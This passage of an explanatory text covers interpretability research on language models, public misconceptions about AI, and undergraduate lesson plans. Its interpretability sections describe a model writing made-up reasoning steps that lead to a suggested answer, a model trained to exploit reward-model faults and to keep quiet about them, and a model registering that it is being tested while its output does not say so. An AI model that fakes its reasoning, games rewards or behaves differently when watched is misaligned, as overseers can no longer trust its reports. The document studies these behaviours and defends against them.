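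Overlapping can work well, but only when few concepts are active at a time, which is normally true of a passage of text. Suppose a network has to store three concepts in two numbers, and uses the lists (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for boats. If a text is only about cats, the network's list is (1, 0). Using each concept's list as weights then gives sums of 1 for cats and −0.5 for both cars and boats, so cats stand out. If all three concepts come up at once, their lists add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost.

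Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) dealt with the overlap by training a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The substitute has 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at any moment. The researchers labelled a feature by reading texts that activate it. For a single prompt, they could then trace which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer, and test the result by suppressing or strengthening those features in the original model. They fixed the labels before running the tests.

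For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". The trace also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

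### How one model adds 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add the ones, carry, and then add the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku used two routes at the same time:

- *A rough route.* Features for "about 36" and "about 60" led to a feature for "the sum is about 92".
- *An exact route for the last digit.* Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" led to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

Combining the two gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The exact route can correct an estimate that is off by up to four in either direction, because any number from 91 to 99 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. The model never carries the 1, but it has in effect memorised the table of one-digit sums, as most people have.

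The researchers found the "6 plus 9" feature active in text that looks nothing like a sum. One example was a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's year is its volume number plus 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995. Replacing the feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed the model's prediction to 1998. The model had evidently learned a piece of arithmetic that it could apply to dates in a bibliography as well as to sums.

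When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This school method works for 36 + 59, but the trace shows that the model used a different one. The model learned to explain sums from its training text, which contains many explanations of addition, nearly all of them describing the school method. It learned to do sums separately, as training adjusted its weights towards right answers, and nothing in that process required its explanations to match its calculations.

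### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

A language model outputs one token at a time, so it could write the second line of a rhyming couplet without planning ahead, starting with anything plausible and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find this when they gave a model the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

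"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how a model completed a rhyming couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it ..." The model had candidates for the last word of the second line before it wrote the first. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then influenced the words in between, including "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

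Three tests support this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". Adding a "green" feature from another poem changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. They also tried both words on 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which scans but doesn't rhyme.

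I find the first two tests more convincing than the third. Forcing in "green" and getting "green" shows that the feature can control the ending, and suppressing "rabbit" shows that the model was relying on that feature in the ordinary case.

Training a model to predict the next token can produce this kind of planning. Poems on the web mostly rhyme, and guessing that a line will end in "rabbit" makes the words leading up to it easier to predict. So a model that works out the ending early gets a lower loss on the middle of the line.

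### Can a model explain itself?

The addition example shows why it is a mistake to ask a chatbot how it reached an answer and treat the reply as a record, since the model predicts that reply in the same way as any other text. Working that the model writes out *before* its answer is different, because the later tokens depend on it, but it can also mislead.

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the trace shows that it got this number by dividing the suggested answer by 5. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755.) When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model changed its written steps to reach that one. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 64, the model computed 8 whatever answer they suggested,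 and its written steps matched its internal ones. So the same model can write out the steps it used or make up steps that lead to a suggested answer, and the two look alike to a reader.

In a separate experiment, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had trained to exploit known faults in the reward models that score answers, such as a supposed tendency to score recipes higher if they include chocolate. The researchers had also penalised the model for mentioning this. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these faults that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. The same 100 openings, without the formatting that marks a conversation, activated it only once. Another of the faults was a tendency to give higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features related to these faults cut the chance that the model would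 write such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The researchers knew roughly what they were looking for, which makes this easier than finding an unknown problem.

Models' accounts of themselves may sometimes be informative. An October 2025 paper listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company posts its interpretability research, found evidence that models can introspect on their internal states. But a reader can't tell an accurate account from an invented one by how it sounds. For a sum or a piece of code, checking the steps is safer than asking the model whether it took them.

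### How far these methods reach

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those cases the researchers explain only a small part of what the model does. Their method studies a substitute model that doesn't match the original exactly, and they fill the gaps with correction terms that they can't interpret.

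The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. In the cosine example, the trace shows the model working back from the suggested answer, but not why it used the suggestion at all. The researchers found planned rhyme words in about half the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether the model improvised the others or the method missed the plan.

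A more basic worry is that interpretability methods may find explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis, which seemed to show brain activity related to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots in the brain without correcting for chance results. If noise makes one spot in 1,000 look responsive, a scan of 50,000 spots will show about 50 false responses.

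Searching millions of features for one that fits a concept carries the same risk. Méloux and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which common methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. These methods include tools that split a network's activity into features, probes, and even tests that change the network's internal numbers. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against rival explanations.

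Some of the work described here already includes such checks. For example, Li and colleagues also ran their Othello probe on an untrained network, where it did much worse. Changing "Texas" to "California" is also unlikely to have produced "Sacramento" by luck. The criticism applies more strongly to an explanation that rests only on a feature's label. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the Claude experiments because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's weights, which makes the problem of scale worse.

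### From full explanation to practical tools

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have since stopped treating a complete account of a model as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven co-authors, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team had moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team now concentrates on safety work likely to have an effect immediately or within six to 18 months.

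One of Lindsey's reasons is that developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no written steps, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Companies also need to find out why their models have done specific things nobody wanted, including attacks on real computer systems.

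One of the practical tools translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

1. Take the list of numbers inside a model at one point in a text.
2. Give the list to a copy of the model, which writes a description in words.
3. Give only the description to a second copy, which tries to rebuild the original list.
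4. Score the result by how close the rebuilt list is to the original, and train both copies by reinforcement learning to raise the score.

If the description leaves out something important, such as that the user is probably a nurse, the second copy can't put it back and the score falls. The descriptions are poor early in training and become more informative as the score improves. But the score measures only how well the second copy rebuilds the numbers, so a description could be partly invented, or even unreadable, and still score well.

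Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by other means. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test when its written output didn't mention this. That matters because a model might behave better during a test than in ordinary use. In another trial, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and agents with the tool did better. Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its products, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

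### Are networks clearer than they looked?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field gave up too early on studying a network's own neurons directly. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that networks were never as tangled as superposition suggests, and that most neurons make sense on their own, even in models with trillions of weights. If so, researchers could study those neurons without first building a substitute for the network. The main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to researchers, but 99–100% do after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

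For language models, Goodfire also reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity raised the loss by only 2.9%, so a small share of the neurons accounts for most of a model's performance at any moment. But on GPT-4's loss of 0.91, a 2.9% increase would be about 0.026, a third of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' models, because their architectures are private.

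Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, a label for every neuron wouldn't explain an answer, because someone would still have to work out how thousands of them combine on a particular prompt. The addition example took a team of researchers to figure out, though it involved only two-digit numbers.

### Is "black box" accurate?

A black box is a device whose inputs and outputs you can see but whose workings you can't. GPT-6 Astra is a black box to anyone outside OpenAI, mainly because OpenAI has chosen to keep it closed. The term poorly describes Olmo 3, which anyone can download, inspect and alter. It also poorly describes the companies' own models as the companies see them, since they can record every number in a calculation, change one, and run the calculation again, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

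Even people who can see all the numbers in a model can rarely tell why it gave a particular answer. Researchers can sometimes trace one, as they did with 95 and "rabbit". But nobody has traced the great majority of answers, including almost any that a student is likely to get from a chatbot, and a good trace would probably leave most of the calculation unexplained. Calling these systems unknowable goes too far, and it discourages people from asking about the parts that a company could publish.

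## What goes wrong when people think of these systems as magic or as mere autocomplete?

Few people will trace how a chatbot reached an answer, so most rely on a rough picture of what it is. Some think of it as magic, a power that works although nobody can explain it. Others think of it as autocomplete, the phone feature that suggests the next word, and conclude that it can't do anything remarkable. Both pictures lead to wrong predictions.

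### Who finds AI magical?

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked four groups, between 64% and 74% of each predicted that people who know more about AI would be more willing to use it. All 36 executives they surveyed at a large European insurer would have aimed AI products at better-informed customers.

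One study of 27 countries measured knowledge of AI with an index of each country's AI talent, based on job titles, courses and online programming activity. It measured willingness to use AI with survey questions such as whether AI products make life easier. Agreement was about six percentage points lower in a country with twice the talent score, or less than four points lower after allowing for income, education and life expectancy. This is weak evidence, because the index measures the size of a country's AI industry more than what an ordinary resident knows.

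Another study gave 234 undergraduates 25 multiple-choice questions about where AI is in use, how it works, how to use it well and what the rules are. The students then read a page that ChatGPT had written about a war. They rated how they would use such a program for four assignments, including a history report and a love poem set in Venice, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submit its text unchanged). Each extra right answer went with a rating 0.05 lower, so a student with 22 right answers would average half a point less than one with 12. About 42% of the students failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, but the result was still statistically significant when they were excluded.

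The next table shows how much of the difference between people the test scores account for, derived from the published statistics.

| Who took part | What the researchers measured | Share accounted for by test scores |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for assignments | 5% |
| 401 online workers | Past use of five kinds of AI tool | 8% |
| 1,006 Americans, matched to the population | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks | 10% |
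| 1,000 online participants | General openness to AI products | 0.5% |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person on 26 tasks | 4% |

So the link shows up across large groups but says very little about any one person.

Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are keener on it because it feels like magic to them. They asked the 1,006 Americans whether they agreed with seven statements, such as that AI "seems like wizardry", and people with lower test scores agreed more. But the researchers estimate that this feeling accounts for only about a tenth to a third of the link between low scores and keenness. Optimism doesn't explain the link, because in the study of general openness, people who knew less about AI thought it less capable and feared it more.

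The effect weakens, and can reverse, when a task doesn't seem to need human qualities. For the last study, Claude wrote ten pairs of tasks, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet and checking its sources. Each participant rated one kind of task on a seven-point scale, from preferring a person to preferring AI. People with five more right answers (out of 17) were 0.6 points less inclined towards AI on tasks that seemed to need a human touch, and 0.4 points more inclined towards it on the others. Better-informed people seem to favour AI for work that looks like computation, which isn't always safe, since language models sometimes make up sources.

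### Does explaining AI put people off?

Tully and colleagues warn that efforts to demystify AI may reduce its appeal. In a summary for marketers, *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, they suggest that companies stress the "magic" to less-informed customers, but caution that these customers may overestimate what AI can do. According to Futurism's *Mirror World*, Tully also thinks consumers should know enough to recognise when AI has important limitations. The researchers measured people's knowledge without trying to change it, so the seven studies can't show what effect teaching would have.

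The link between knowing less about AI and using it more may be weaker for chatbots than the headline result suggests. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the study of past use, which had averaged use of writing assistants such as ChatGPT with that of image generators, scheduling tools, website builders and health apps. About two thirds of participants had used a writing assistant, but only a minority had used each of the others. From the least to the most knowledgeable participants, the estimated chance of never having used the other tools rose from 50% to 82%. For writing assistants it rose only from 27% to 35%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. That result isn't stable, because the link for writing assistants became statistically significant after adjusting for the same factors as the original paper.

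Some surveys suggest the opposite. *AI literacy as a potential mediator between attitude and self-efficacy* reports a correlation of 0.38 between AI literacy and willingness to use AI among 221 nurses. *Mechanisms of nurses’ AI use intention formation in Sichuan, Yunnan, and Beijing* also reports a positive link among 878 nurses in China. These surveys used rating scales instead of a test with right answers. People who like AI and use it often probably rate their own skills more highly, so the two kinds of study may be measuring different things.

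Even if explaining AI reduces its appeal, some of that appeal may not have been deserved. In an experiment on health questions, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), researchers gave people structured information about the risks of relying on a language model. Trust fell most among people who scored low on a test of AI knowledge, while high scorers became more confident in their decisions.

### Powerful, mysterious and nobody's fault

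Thinking of AI as magic also affects whom people blame when something goes wrong. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) use their title for a way of talking about AI that claims a system is accurate enough to act on but that nobody can explain how it works. Together, these claims protect whoever built or uses the system. The claimed accuracy gives people a reason not to dispute a decision, and if the decision turns out badly, the builders or users can say they couldn't have known because nobody understands the system.

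One example is a 2018 study in which a program guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. It was right for 81% of the men and 71% of the women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. The researchers concluded that faces contain more information about orientation than the human brain can interpret, and suggested that hormones before birth might be the reason. The program's accuracy is poor evidence for this, because the program may have picked up how people present themselves in dating photographs. The study also included only white faces.

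*Smoke & Mirrors* (Thomasen and Kellen, 2025) describes claims of magic as a strategy for avoiding legal or moral responsibility. Showing that it is a strategy would take evidence of what companies intended, which is harder to get than evidence of what they said. The systems are also partly mysterious. Nobody can fully explain most of a model's answers, because of the network's scale as well as the company's secrecy. But someone can still be responsible for those answers, because a company that can't explain an answer can still measure how often its system is wrong and decide not to use it.

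### The airline and its chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the reduction could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for a refund within a week of the first purchase, but the airline refused.

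In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers interpreted this as, in effect, a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and held the airline "responsible for all the information on its website".

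The case fits Campolo and Crawford's account only in part. The airline did try to distance itself from what its chatbot had produced, but nothing in the decision suggests that it called the chatbot powerful or mysterious. The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT came out, so it may not have been a language model. Barry Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

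Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its information accurate. That finding didn't require knowing how the chatbot worked, so the same approach could apply to a system that nobody can explain. It would be harder to use where the right answer is in dispute, as in a medical diagnosis. A small-claims ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

### Reading intentions into strange answers

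People who see a chatbot as mysterious may think it has a will of its own. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, asked 20 people to use ChatGPT 3.5 until it gave nonsensical replies, and then interviewed them. People with a computer science background or a lot of practice with language models interpreted the nonsense as an error. Novices thought the model was acting on its own. The chatbot had seemed like a polite helper, but participants now saw it as an "alien", or as something humanlike and possibly hostile.

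Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this reaction is, and the model is now old. But the novices misunderstood the cause. One unlucky draw of a token can derail a whole reply without any intent in the system.

Friendly output can also mislead people. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates' own conversations. The best predictor of a student using ChatGPT more the following week was an apology from it, ahead of any kind of completed task. This might be because students who persist with a problem also prompt more apologies. An apology doesn't change the model's weights, so the same mistake can return in a new conversation.

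### Six half-truths

The autocomplete picture starts from a fact, that a model outputs probabilities for the next token, and treats it as a full description. Lin sorts out this error and five others with four distinctions:

- what pretraining rewards, as opposed to what the finished product does;
- the probabilities a model has learned, as opposed to one answer drawn from them;
- the weights, the context and external storage, which people lump together as "memory";
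- being good at a task, as opposed to being an agent with beliefs and aims.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete, or parrots | Pretraining rewards predicting the next token | The training goal and the finished product |
| Models are the average of the internet | Pretraining fits the patterns of a huge collection of text | Learned probabilities and single answers |
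| Models just memorise their training text | They compress it, and sometimes copy it | Kinds of memory |
| Models remember everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use, but a product may save notes | Kinds of memory |
| Post-training is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | Changes to the weights and filters around them |
| Models think like people, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill and agency |

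Lin offers an argument without new data and says it doesn't settle whether models understand. The argument is mainly useful for suggesting what to check. For example, GeneGPT, a system that gives a language model access to genetic databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Someone who judged GeneGPT by the fact that its model predicts tokens would have underestimated it.

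Bad descriptions also get into rules. The publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science tell researchers that language models can't replicate human creative and critical thinking. That sweeping claim about minds doesn't help an editor decide what to check in a manuscript. Lin suggests asking which task is involved and how reliably the system does it. After lawyers in the American case *Mata v. Avianca* cited cases that a chatbot had invented, some courts issued orders about "AI use" in general. A rule requiring lawyers to look up every case they cite would directly address the danger of invented sources.

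### Three slogans

Emily Bender and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper about the scale of language models, the origins of their data and the harms of human-like text. According to Lin, the idea that models stitch words together without reference to meaning was only one part of the argument. "Stochastic" means involving chance, which accurately describes how the software draws tokens. The parrot comparison is fair in that models absorb the slant of their training text and sometimes repeat its wording. But a parrot can only repeat what it has heard, so the comparison implies that a model will be useless on a new problem. GPT-6 Astra's success with First Proof's research problems contradicts that.

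In *The New Yorker* in 2023, the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a "blurry JPEG of the web." A JPEG saves space by discarding some of a picture's detail, and the software that displays it fills the gaps with something plausible. The comparison is apt in terms of size. DeepSeek-R1's base model trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, or about 65 terabytes of text at 4.5 characters a token. Its 671 billion weights take up about 0.7 terabytes at one byte each, about a hundredth of the size. With so much missing, the model will fill some gaps wrongly, particularly for rare facts.

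Comparing a language model to a blurry, compressed copy of the web is misleading in two ways. Blur is visible in a picture, but a birthday that a model makes up looks like a real one. A compressed copy also can't be better than the original, but R1-Zero became much better at competition mathematics through reinforcement learning, without training on any more web text.

A language model learns probabilities for different continuations of a text, so it is misleading to call it an "average of the internet". Suppose half the web pages about a bridge give its opening year as 1890 and half give 1910. The average is 1900, which is on none of the pages. A model trained on them would give each of the two years a probability of about a half, and answer with one of them. Its probabilities also depend on the text so far, so the opening of a physics paper and the opening of a teenager's diary get very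 different continuations.

The slogan describes how chatbots often sound. Lin cites a study in which readers judged individual stories written with AI help to be more creative, but the stories were more similar to each other. Lin attributes much of this blandness to companies' choices, such as low temperatures, post-training that favours generic phrasing, and the same standing instructions for everyone. So the way to test the claim is to change the prompt and the temperature and see whether the answers stay bland.

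People who think of a language model as mere autocomplete can wrongly conclude that its work must be mediocre. PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads scientific papers, was right on 85.2% of the questions it answered in a test about the research literature. PhD-level experts scored 73.8%, with full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. Because PaperQA2 looks things up, the result measures what the whole system can do, not what its model knows by itself.

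Critics who object to treating these systems as magic can also be too dismissive of them. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program rather than a language model, beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly through a move that a *Wired* reporter called beautiful. Campolo and Crawford object to talk of genius and describe the program as analysing patterns in a huge set of past games. But AlphaGo had also improved by playing against itself, and a human professional would almost never have made that move. It is correct to call the program mathematical optimisation, but that description wouldn't have led anyone to expect the move.

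### The best case for the deflationary view

People who call these systems autocomplete have a good record of predicting their failures. McCoy and colleagues expected GPT-4 to have trouble decoding ciphers when the message was unlikely text, because the model was trained to predict the next token. That training may also explain why models fail riddles that have been changed to remove the trick. Someone who believed the models reasoned as people do would have had no reason to expect either mistake.

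They can also credit the successes to the system around the model. Lin accepts that in several famous cases of mathematical discovery the novelty came from a search with an automatic checker, not from the model alone. But a checker only rejects wrong attempts, so something has to propose a correct one. If "autocomplete" includes proposing good proofs, calling a model autocomplete is no reason to expect little of it.

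Monti et al.'s (2026) strongest argument is that language models aren't designed to represent the world. They also cite evidence that people judge a chatbot's information to be more accurate when it comes with human-like cues. Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model would produce falsehoods even if it were trained only on true statements, which supports the concern about truth. This is a good reason to check what a model writes, but a weaker reason to think that a model can't represent anything, since the Othello network learned to keep track of the board without being designed to.

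Accurate warnings can make people careful, so we don't need an inexact slogan like "it's just autocomplete" to do it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk with a language model instructed to change their political views. Some of them first read a short warning that such models can be set up to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in their beliefs by about half, and it didn't significantly reduce their trust in generative AI. Calling the model "just autocomplete" would have been a worse warning, because people don't expect autocomplete to change their minds.

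## How can undergraduates be taught how language models work?

Besides magic and autocomplete, many students picture a search engine that invents an answer when it can't find one. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students in Abu Dhabi why language models hallucinate. Several described a database that the model searches. One wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data". Others blamed a bug in the code or a badly written prompt. Most students, though, attributed hallucinations to the way models generate text, and over 40% of those comments correctly mentioned prediction.

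Picturing a language model as a database leads students to blame made-up answers on missing entries, and so to expect that more and better data would end them. Kalai and colleagues prove that even error-free training text wouldn't end them. The picture is easy to form, since some chatbots do search the web. It may also carry over from an older view of the internet. Ammari and colleagues cite research from 2008 in which undergraduates pictured the internet as a "huge information resource", with no sense of what lay behind it.

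Shoufan and Esmaeil also asked how the students spot hallucinations. Only 46% of the comments described a check, and nearly a third of those checks used the same chatbot, for example by asking how confident it was. The rest relied on the answer seeming illogical, too long or off the point, which would miss a well-written mistake. The students had technical training, answered in their own words and may have looked things up first, so other students may know less.

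### Lessons that researchers have measured

In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) had first-year students train a model themselves. Their tool, the Little Language Machine, runs in a web browser on an ordinary laptop. A student chooses a text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, starts the training, and watches the model's output change from random characters to something like sentences within minutes.

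In a compulsory computing course at a Finnish university, 162 students used the tool as homework before the course had covered machine learning. Before and after using it, they explained how and why language models sometimes produce wrong or nonsensical text. The share who cited the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Mentions of failed web searches or bad translation from English into Finnish fell from 37 to 10.

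The study had no control group and no later test. The students also answered the second time soon after an exercise about training data, so some may have repeated what they had just seen. Their new explanation is also incomplete. Many wrote that the data set was too small or the training too short, which is true of a toy model but doesn't explain why a model trained on trillions of words makes up a birthday. A teacher who uses the tool has to explain that too.

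*Skepticism vs. Convenience* (O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) describes two 75-minute sessions for physics students at Virginia Tech. The students first used a chatbot to learn about the Doppler effect, the change in pitch when a listener or a source of sound moves. Nearly all of them solved a practice problem with a moving listener, and most rated their understanding at 7 or more out of 10. Then they put the chatbot away and tried a problem with a moving source, which needs a different formula. A listener moving towards a 1,000-hertz siren at a tenth of the speed of sound hears 1,000 × 1.1 = 1,100 hertz, but if the siren moves towards the listener at that speed, the listener hears 1,000 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1,111 hertz. Most students got the second problem wrong, many of them confidently.

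The instructors then explained how language models work and discussed research on how these models affect learning. The students filled in a survey before and after the lesson.

| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Help from a model can leave me with false confidence | 58% | 88% |
| Using a model to generate solutions makes me less likely to develop understanding | 63% | 85% |
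| Models solve problems better than the average physics student | 54% | 32% |
| Models solve introductory physics problems accurately | 79% | 82% |

This lesson had no control group either. Fifty-three students answered the first survey and 42 the second, and the answers were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match each student's answers before and after. Even if all 11 missing students had disagreed about false confidence, agreement would still have been about two thirds, so dropout probably doesn't explain the whole rise. The researchers tested 18 statements without adjusting for the chance that some changes would appear significant by luck. Eight changed significantly by the usual standard, but only three would pass a strict correction. One of the three is the rise in worry about false confidence, though the Doppler problems may have contributed more to it than the explanation of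 models did.

The fall from 54% to 32% also passes, and it is a warning to teachers. The instructors hadn't played down what models can do, and had sometimes pointed out how accurate they are on introductory physics. Yet one student wrote "I didn't know they were probability machines" and reported trusting AI less. Models now solve research problems in mathematics, so this belief probably became less accurate. A lesson that explains only how models work can move students from seeing them as magic to seeing them as autocomplete.

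### Controlled studies

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 274 American adults. Some watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI, and the others took a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which they played the role of the model. Tutorial participants predicted the next token, imitated example answers, and picked the better of two replies, while a loss or reward on the screen changed with each choice. Afterwards, a chatbot tried to persuade everyone to donate to a charity, hand over money for no good reason, or choose a particular hotel.

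People who had done the tutorial rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, against 51.4 for the video group. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower, which would reduce a request's success rate from 32% to about 22%. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 66% lower to 1% lower. No real money changed hands. The tutorial also included examples of manipulation, so the warning may have mattered more than the explanation of how the models work. Self-rated literacy didn't predict who resisted persuasion.

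*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study closer to classroom conditions, compared pupils aged about 13 to 15 who had a short AI workshop with pupils who didn't. It reports that the workshop helped pupils manage a language model better during science exercises. Classes got the workshop according to their timetable, and the comparison covers 116 of the 162 pupils who started. Neither study focused on undergraduates or measured whether people's understanding of language models became more accurate. The case for any particular university lesson therefore depends on before-and-after surveys and on whether its content is correct.

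### The first class: prediction

The plan below borrows from these lessons, but nobody has tested the combination. It follows the same order as *AI Unplugged* (2026), a set of activities for university students. Students do a task by hand, explain how they made their choices, and then learn the formal version.

An instructor can spend the first five minutes having students write down why chatbots sometimes state things that are false, then collect the answers and keep them for the end.

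The counting step uses a page of a children's book, as in *LLMs Unplugged* (2026), a free set of classroom activities. Students tally which words follow each word, then write a new text by rolling a die to choose each next word. If "the" has three tallies for "dog", two for "lion" and one for "frog", a roll of 1 to 3 means "dog", 4 or 5 means "lion", and 6 means "frog". The teacher can tell them, "Follow the tallies even when the sentence sounds wrong. If you choose the word you like, you're using your own knowledge of English instead of the tallies." *Act Out An LLM*, a similar lesson on a Gettysburg College site, lists students' existing sense of which words go together as a weakness of the activity.

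Instructors can give half the room a different text, so that the two halves produce different sentences. Swift's web page for the project, *LLMs Unplugged*, describes a workshop that used English and Luritja versions of a poem. Luritja is an Aboriginal language of central Australia, and models built from that version produced text in Luritja.

For the guessing game, show the beginning of a sentence and have each student spread 100 points over the words that might come next. The score is the number of points on the word that really comes next. Say: "You must spend all 100 points. Then write down what you needed to know." Four sentences are enough:

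- A horse and a cow have eaten their fill of grass and go home to the… This one is adapted from Bergstrom and West, in *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, a lesson in their free online course. Most people say "barn".
- "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase. We need a smaller…" Grammar allows either noun, so students have to think about which object goes inside which.
- "It broke after two days and nobody answered my emails. Overall I'm very…" To do well here, it helps to know whether the review is favourable. CSET describes a 2017 OpenAI model trained only to predict the next character of product reviews. Part of it turned out to be extremely good at telling good reviews from bad ones.
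- "My aunt's birthday is in…" Nobody knows, so the sensible player puts about eight points on each month. Ask who left it blank. Nobody could, because the rules didn't allow it.

Economist Writing Every Day's *Telephone Classroom Game for Teaching Large Language Models* (2026) offers a quicker version, in which each player proposes two words and the next player picks a favourite. Choosing between the two words by flipping a coin would be closer to what a language model does.

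Students then open the Little Language Machine. Half of them train a model on children's stories and half on Shakespeare. Before they press start, the teacher asks them to write down what they expect to see. They then copy out one line at the beginning, one after a minute and one after five minutes. The smallest version has two million weights, while DeepSeek-R1 has over 300,000 times as many. If the laptops fail, the teacher can do one run on the projector. The class ends with five minutes for questions.

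| Step | Idea | Likely misunderstanding | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting (25 minutes) | A model gives probabilities for the next token, and its training text shapes them | ChatGPT is a giant table of tallies with a small vocabulary | No table could cover sentences that nobody has written. A real model calculates the probabilities from its weights, for tens of thousands of tokens |
| Guessing (15 minutes) | Good prediction takes knowledge, and the rules can force a guess | The model guesses the way we do | It has to be good at the same game, but its calculations may be quite different from ours |
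| Tiny model (25 minutes) | Nobody writes the rules of spelling or grammar into the model | With enough text, a model would never be wrong | More text improves the spelling, but no web page gives your aunt's birthday |

### The second class: training and testing

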